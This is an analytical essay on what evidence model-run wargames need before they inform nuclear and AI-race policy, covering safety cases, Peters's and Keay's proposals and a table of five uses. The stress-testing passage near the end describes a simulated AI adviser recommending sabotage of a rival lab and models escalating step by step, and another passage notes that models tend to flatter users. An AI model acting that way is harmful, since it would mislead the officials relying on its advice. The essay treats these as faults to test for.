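A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It is auditable if outsiders can check it. Matlin and Riedl think ordinary benchmarks can't supply the evidence. They also don't count a wargame as a safety case, since it can expose failures without showing that none remain.

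The simulation of AI evaluation by Dave and colleagues gives an idea of what an audit could check. They list their evidence under four headings, which would translate to a chip-ban game roughly as follows:

- **Data:** whether the numbers of chips and researchers match real estimates.
- **Concept:** whether the game includes the responses that could defeat a ban, such as smuggling.
- **Code:** whether the program applies the rules correctly and keeps each player's secrets.
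- **Operation:** whether the result survives a change of model, or the replacement of models with fixed rules.

An auditor could reject a claim about smuggling, for instance, if the action menu had no way to smuggle.

The concern is much older than language models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) cites a 1979 argument by Brewer and Blair that computer simulations can't capture the complexity of real crises and so may mislead policymakers.

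The demand for a safety case seems too broad if "inform" covers every use. Governments use human wargames without one, even though those games also have biased players and opaque rulings. An official who gets a good idea from a model-run game and checks it elsewhere takes little risk. But the demand seems reasonable for a claim such as "this ban makes war less likely", particularly because 2,000 runs can look more authoritative than a conversation among 12 experts.

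Some evidence suggests that military users won't automatically believe a model's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. This is reassuring about individual users, but it doesn't address decision laundering, because the officials involved may know that the simulation is weak. According to the study, bad uses of AI can result from decisions at the top of an organisation.

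### The case for using simulations

Payne thinks simulation could be "a powerful tool for exploring crisis dynamics", provided that researchers can establish where models reason as people do and where they don't. That is hard to establish, but Payne treats it as a research programme rather than a reason to stop.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) makes a stronger case. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use models to estimate how an enemy would respond to American attacks. The models would take account of leaders' profiles, each side's forces and aims, and how much each side has at stake. Peters opposes letting AI decide on nuclear use or choose targets.

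Peters illustrates this with made-up odds for China's response if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The odds are 68% for large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20% for no response, 10% for a nuclear strike on Guam, and 2% for one on Hawaii, so the total chance of a nuclear response is 12%. If the model overstates that chance fourfold, as in the sabotage example, the true figure is 3%, and if it understates it fourfold, it is 48%. A president might well order the attack at 3% but would be reckless to do so at 48%.

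Peters argues that if models can predict an enemy's response better than people can, it is irresponsible not to use them. That is hard to dispute, but nobody has shown that models can predict responses better than people in a nuclear war. Peters's strongest point is that planners have to make these estimates anyway, and their own guesses are no better tested. Peters also wants models to rank strike options by how likely each is to end a war. This use needs less evidence, because the ranking can be right even if every estimated probability is wrong.

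Others say they don't want predictions. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes simulating a 2030 war over Taiwan and a 2035 war involving the United States, China and Russia. The model receives doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and must weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, the simulated leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose in one region, before their state's survival was at risk.

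A statement about when leaders tend to use nuclear weapons is close to a prediction, although Keay calls this exploration. Keay also reports that human tabletop exercises led to the same conclusion. That agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because the text given to the model included insights from wargames and may have contained the conclusion.

Panda and Reddie want AI to help build and run wargames for people, but object to treating games between models as wargaming. In their War on the Rocks essay, they call this a "category error", because they define wargaming as a method for studying how people think. They accept that games between models can help researchers understand models, but think these games offer little insight into a nuclear conflict controlled by people. League and Dawson agree, but expect future decisions to come from people and AI working together, and want the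 definition of wargaming to cover any decision-maker. Their broader definition seems right for AI races, where a government may ask a model what to do about a rival's breakthrough.

League and Dawson propose a series of controlled experiments. They would first find the source of escalation, then test when models stop reasoning and start reciting history, by gradually changing a historical scenario until the model departs from what really happened. Next, they would check which findings hold across models. They also propose comparing models with human players and with mathematically optimal play, but acknowledge that none of these comparisons would fully calibrate a model for nuclear war. Storing a model locally would prevent its developer from updating it during a study, but might rule out the newest models, which could be the ones officials use.

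### Five uses, by the evidence they need

These proposals need very different amounts of evidence. The least demanding use comes first.

| Use | Evidence needed | What more runs add |
|---|---|---|
| Finding overlooked moves | Experts judge some of the moves plausible and new | More ideas, with diminishing returns |
| Rehearsing human players | The model responds to players, and someone checks its facts | A chance to find faults before the event |
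| Stress-testing models that advise decision-makers | The test uses the same model, prompt and tools as the real adviser | Rare failures |
| Comparing policies | The direction of the effect holds across models and wordings, and in some human games | A smaller margin of error on the difference |
| Estimating probabilities | The model's odds match how often similar real events happened | Less random error, with the bias unchanged |

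A government could ask its experts to list every way Beijing might respond to a chip ban, then run the game 500 times and look for responses they missed. Adding one good response to the list would justify the cost of the runs.

A lab could rehearse a government takeover with a model playing the White House. The Arctic game suggests that even an old model can put experienced people under useful pressure, though a facilitator would need to catch its mistakes. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues warn that models tend to please their users, so a simulated opponent may confirm the assumptions the exercise is meant to challenge.

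Stress-testing is the use that Matlin and Riedl endorse for open-ended games today. A model under test doesn't have to resemble a human leader, because the test is of its own behaviour. If a model acting as an adviser recommends sabotaging a rival lab in a simulated race, its developer has found a real fault. *AI as Strategist* (2026) reports experiments in which even models that were aware of escalation risks could escalate through a series of moves and countermoves. Testing with single questions might miss this fault.

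A result with no bad recommendations proves less, because an adviser that never recommends sabotage in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate as high as 0.3% in that scenario and a much higher rate in others. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach also stresses the need to find out where AI might make human decisions worse. A full test would therefore include officials who receive the model's advice, since they might reject a bad recommendation or make a mild one more extreme.

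Comparing policies requires some evidence from outside the simulation. Researchers could use thousands of model-run games to rank ten versions of an inspection treaty, then have people play the top two. If the second-ranked version did better in the human games, the researchers would know not to trust the ranking of the other eight.

Estimating probabilities requires a track record. If a model gives a 10% chance to each of 100 comparable events, about ten should happen, and even with 100 events the test has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Researchers could build such a record for fairly common events, such as new export controls, but not for sabotage between superpowers on the verge of AGI. Running the game more times would therefore not test the 40% in the sabotage example.
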